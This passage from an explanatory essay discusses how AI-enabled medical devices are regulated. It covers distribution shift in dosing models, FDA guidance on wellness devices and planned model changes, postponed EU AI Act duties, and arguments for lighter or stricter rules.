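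The condition about independent review also protects patients less than it seems to. Under distribution shift, a program can apply an equation correctly and still give a wrong estimate, because the equation doesn't suit the hospital's patients. A pharmacist can check the calculation, but needs local reference measurements to check whether the equation suits those patients.

The agency revised its guidance on wellness products in the same month. A wearable that estimates a physiological value such as blood pressure or oxygen saturation without piercing the skin can now count as a wellness product if the manufacturer offers it only for general health. The product must not claim to diagnose disease, replace an authorised medical device or prompt a specific treatment. If its values resemble clinical ones, the manufacturer must have validated them. The classification depends on intended use, but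 a person who sees a normal oxygen reading during an infection may well decide not to call a doctor, even if the device is sold only for general health.

Two other documents remain drafts. One covers what developers of AI-enabled devices should submit and how they should manage a device over its life. The FDA released it on 7 January 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Dumps Trio of Device-Related Guidances Prior to Administration Change*. MedTech Dive reported that the agency planned to finish it in fiscal 2026 only if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which was published on 1 October 2026.

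The other draft, also from January 2025, recommends that pulse oximeter makers provide better evidence of accuracy across skin tones, because the devices read too high on darker skin. Taylor places it on the second-tier list, so it may not be final by the end of the fiscal year either. Even final guidance is not binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it when they need the agency's clearance.

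The FDA's guidance on planned model changes is final, and an FDA list dates it to 4 December 2024. A developer can include in its original application a plan that describes the intended changes, their risks, and how it will test them. If the agency authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. A plan might let each hospital add a capped offset based on 20 randomly chosen reference measurements and tested on further patients. It would not cover an unforeseen shift, such as one that required a new slope or another input.

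The FDA is also considering how to grade risk. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August paper from the agency's device centre with two scales, one for how far the software acts on its own and one for how much harm follows if people rely on a wrong output. The August paper covers generative AI and is not binding on the FDA, but the same scales would separate an insulin pump from a program that suggests a tacrolimus dose to a pharmacist. The first scale is based on the assumption that supervision by a clinician lowers the risk, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that it does so less than one might hope.

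### The postponed European duties

The European Union's AI Act classes most AI in medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, as is generally the case for dosing software. Several duties for high-risk systems directly address distribution shift. Training and test data must take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. Developers must keep logs, monitor performance after sale and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The law specifically mentions automation bias as a risk in that oversight.

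None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by purpose, such as those used in hiring. For AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Europe's medical device regulations already require clinical evidence and reports of serious incidents, but they cover training data in much less detail than the Act does.

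The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market until their developers change the design significantly. The delay therefore allows more systems to qualify for the exemption, and it gives developers a reason to put off major updates, even those that would correct for a distribution shift.

### Lighter or stricter rules?

Supporters of lighter rules can point to patients who would benefit from a device while it awaits approval. Tandem Diabetes Care cites a randomised trial in pregnant women with type 1 diabetes, in which its automated system increased time in the target glucose range by about three hours a day. In another trial, of more than 300 people with type 2 diabetes, HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, fell by 0.9 percentage points with the system and 0.3 without it. The figures come from a company release, though leading medical journals published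 both trials. The results are good evidence for automated dosing but weaker evidence for lighter rules, since the company ran such trials partly to satisfy regulators.

Distribution shift provides a better argument. Review before sale can't test a model at every hospital, and a model that passes may fail later when a laboratory changes its assay. If each correction needed a new application, hospitals would keep using models they knew were out of date. The guidance on planned changes partly solves this problem for commercial products.

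Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate regulatory framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Such a model is trained on the hospital's own patients, which removes one major source of shift. Its estimates can still become wrong when treatment habits change, and a small hospital unit may have too few reference measurements to detect the errors.

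The argument for stricter rules is that these errors are hard to see. A buyer can't tell when an oxygen reading is two points too high, so unsafe products may sell as well as safe ones, and the people harmed may never learn why. FDA oversight did not prevent the injuries from the two recalled devices, but manufacturers of regulated devices must report serious injuries, and those reports helped reveal the scale of both problems. A company that sells a similar sensor as a wellness product has no comparable duty, and a death after a falsely reassuring reading could be mistaken for the natural course of an illness.

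Reporting rules also cost less than long trials and don't delay a product's sale. They would be more useful for learned dosing models if they covered errors as well as injuries, because a hospital with 20 reference measurements can discover that its estimates are 1.5 L/h too low before anyone is hurt. The developer could then warn every other hospital that uses the model.
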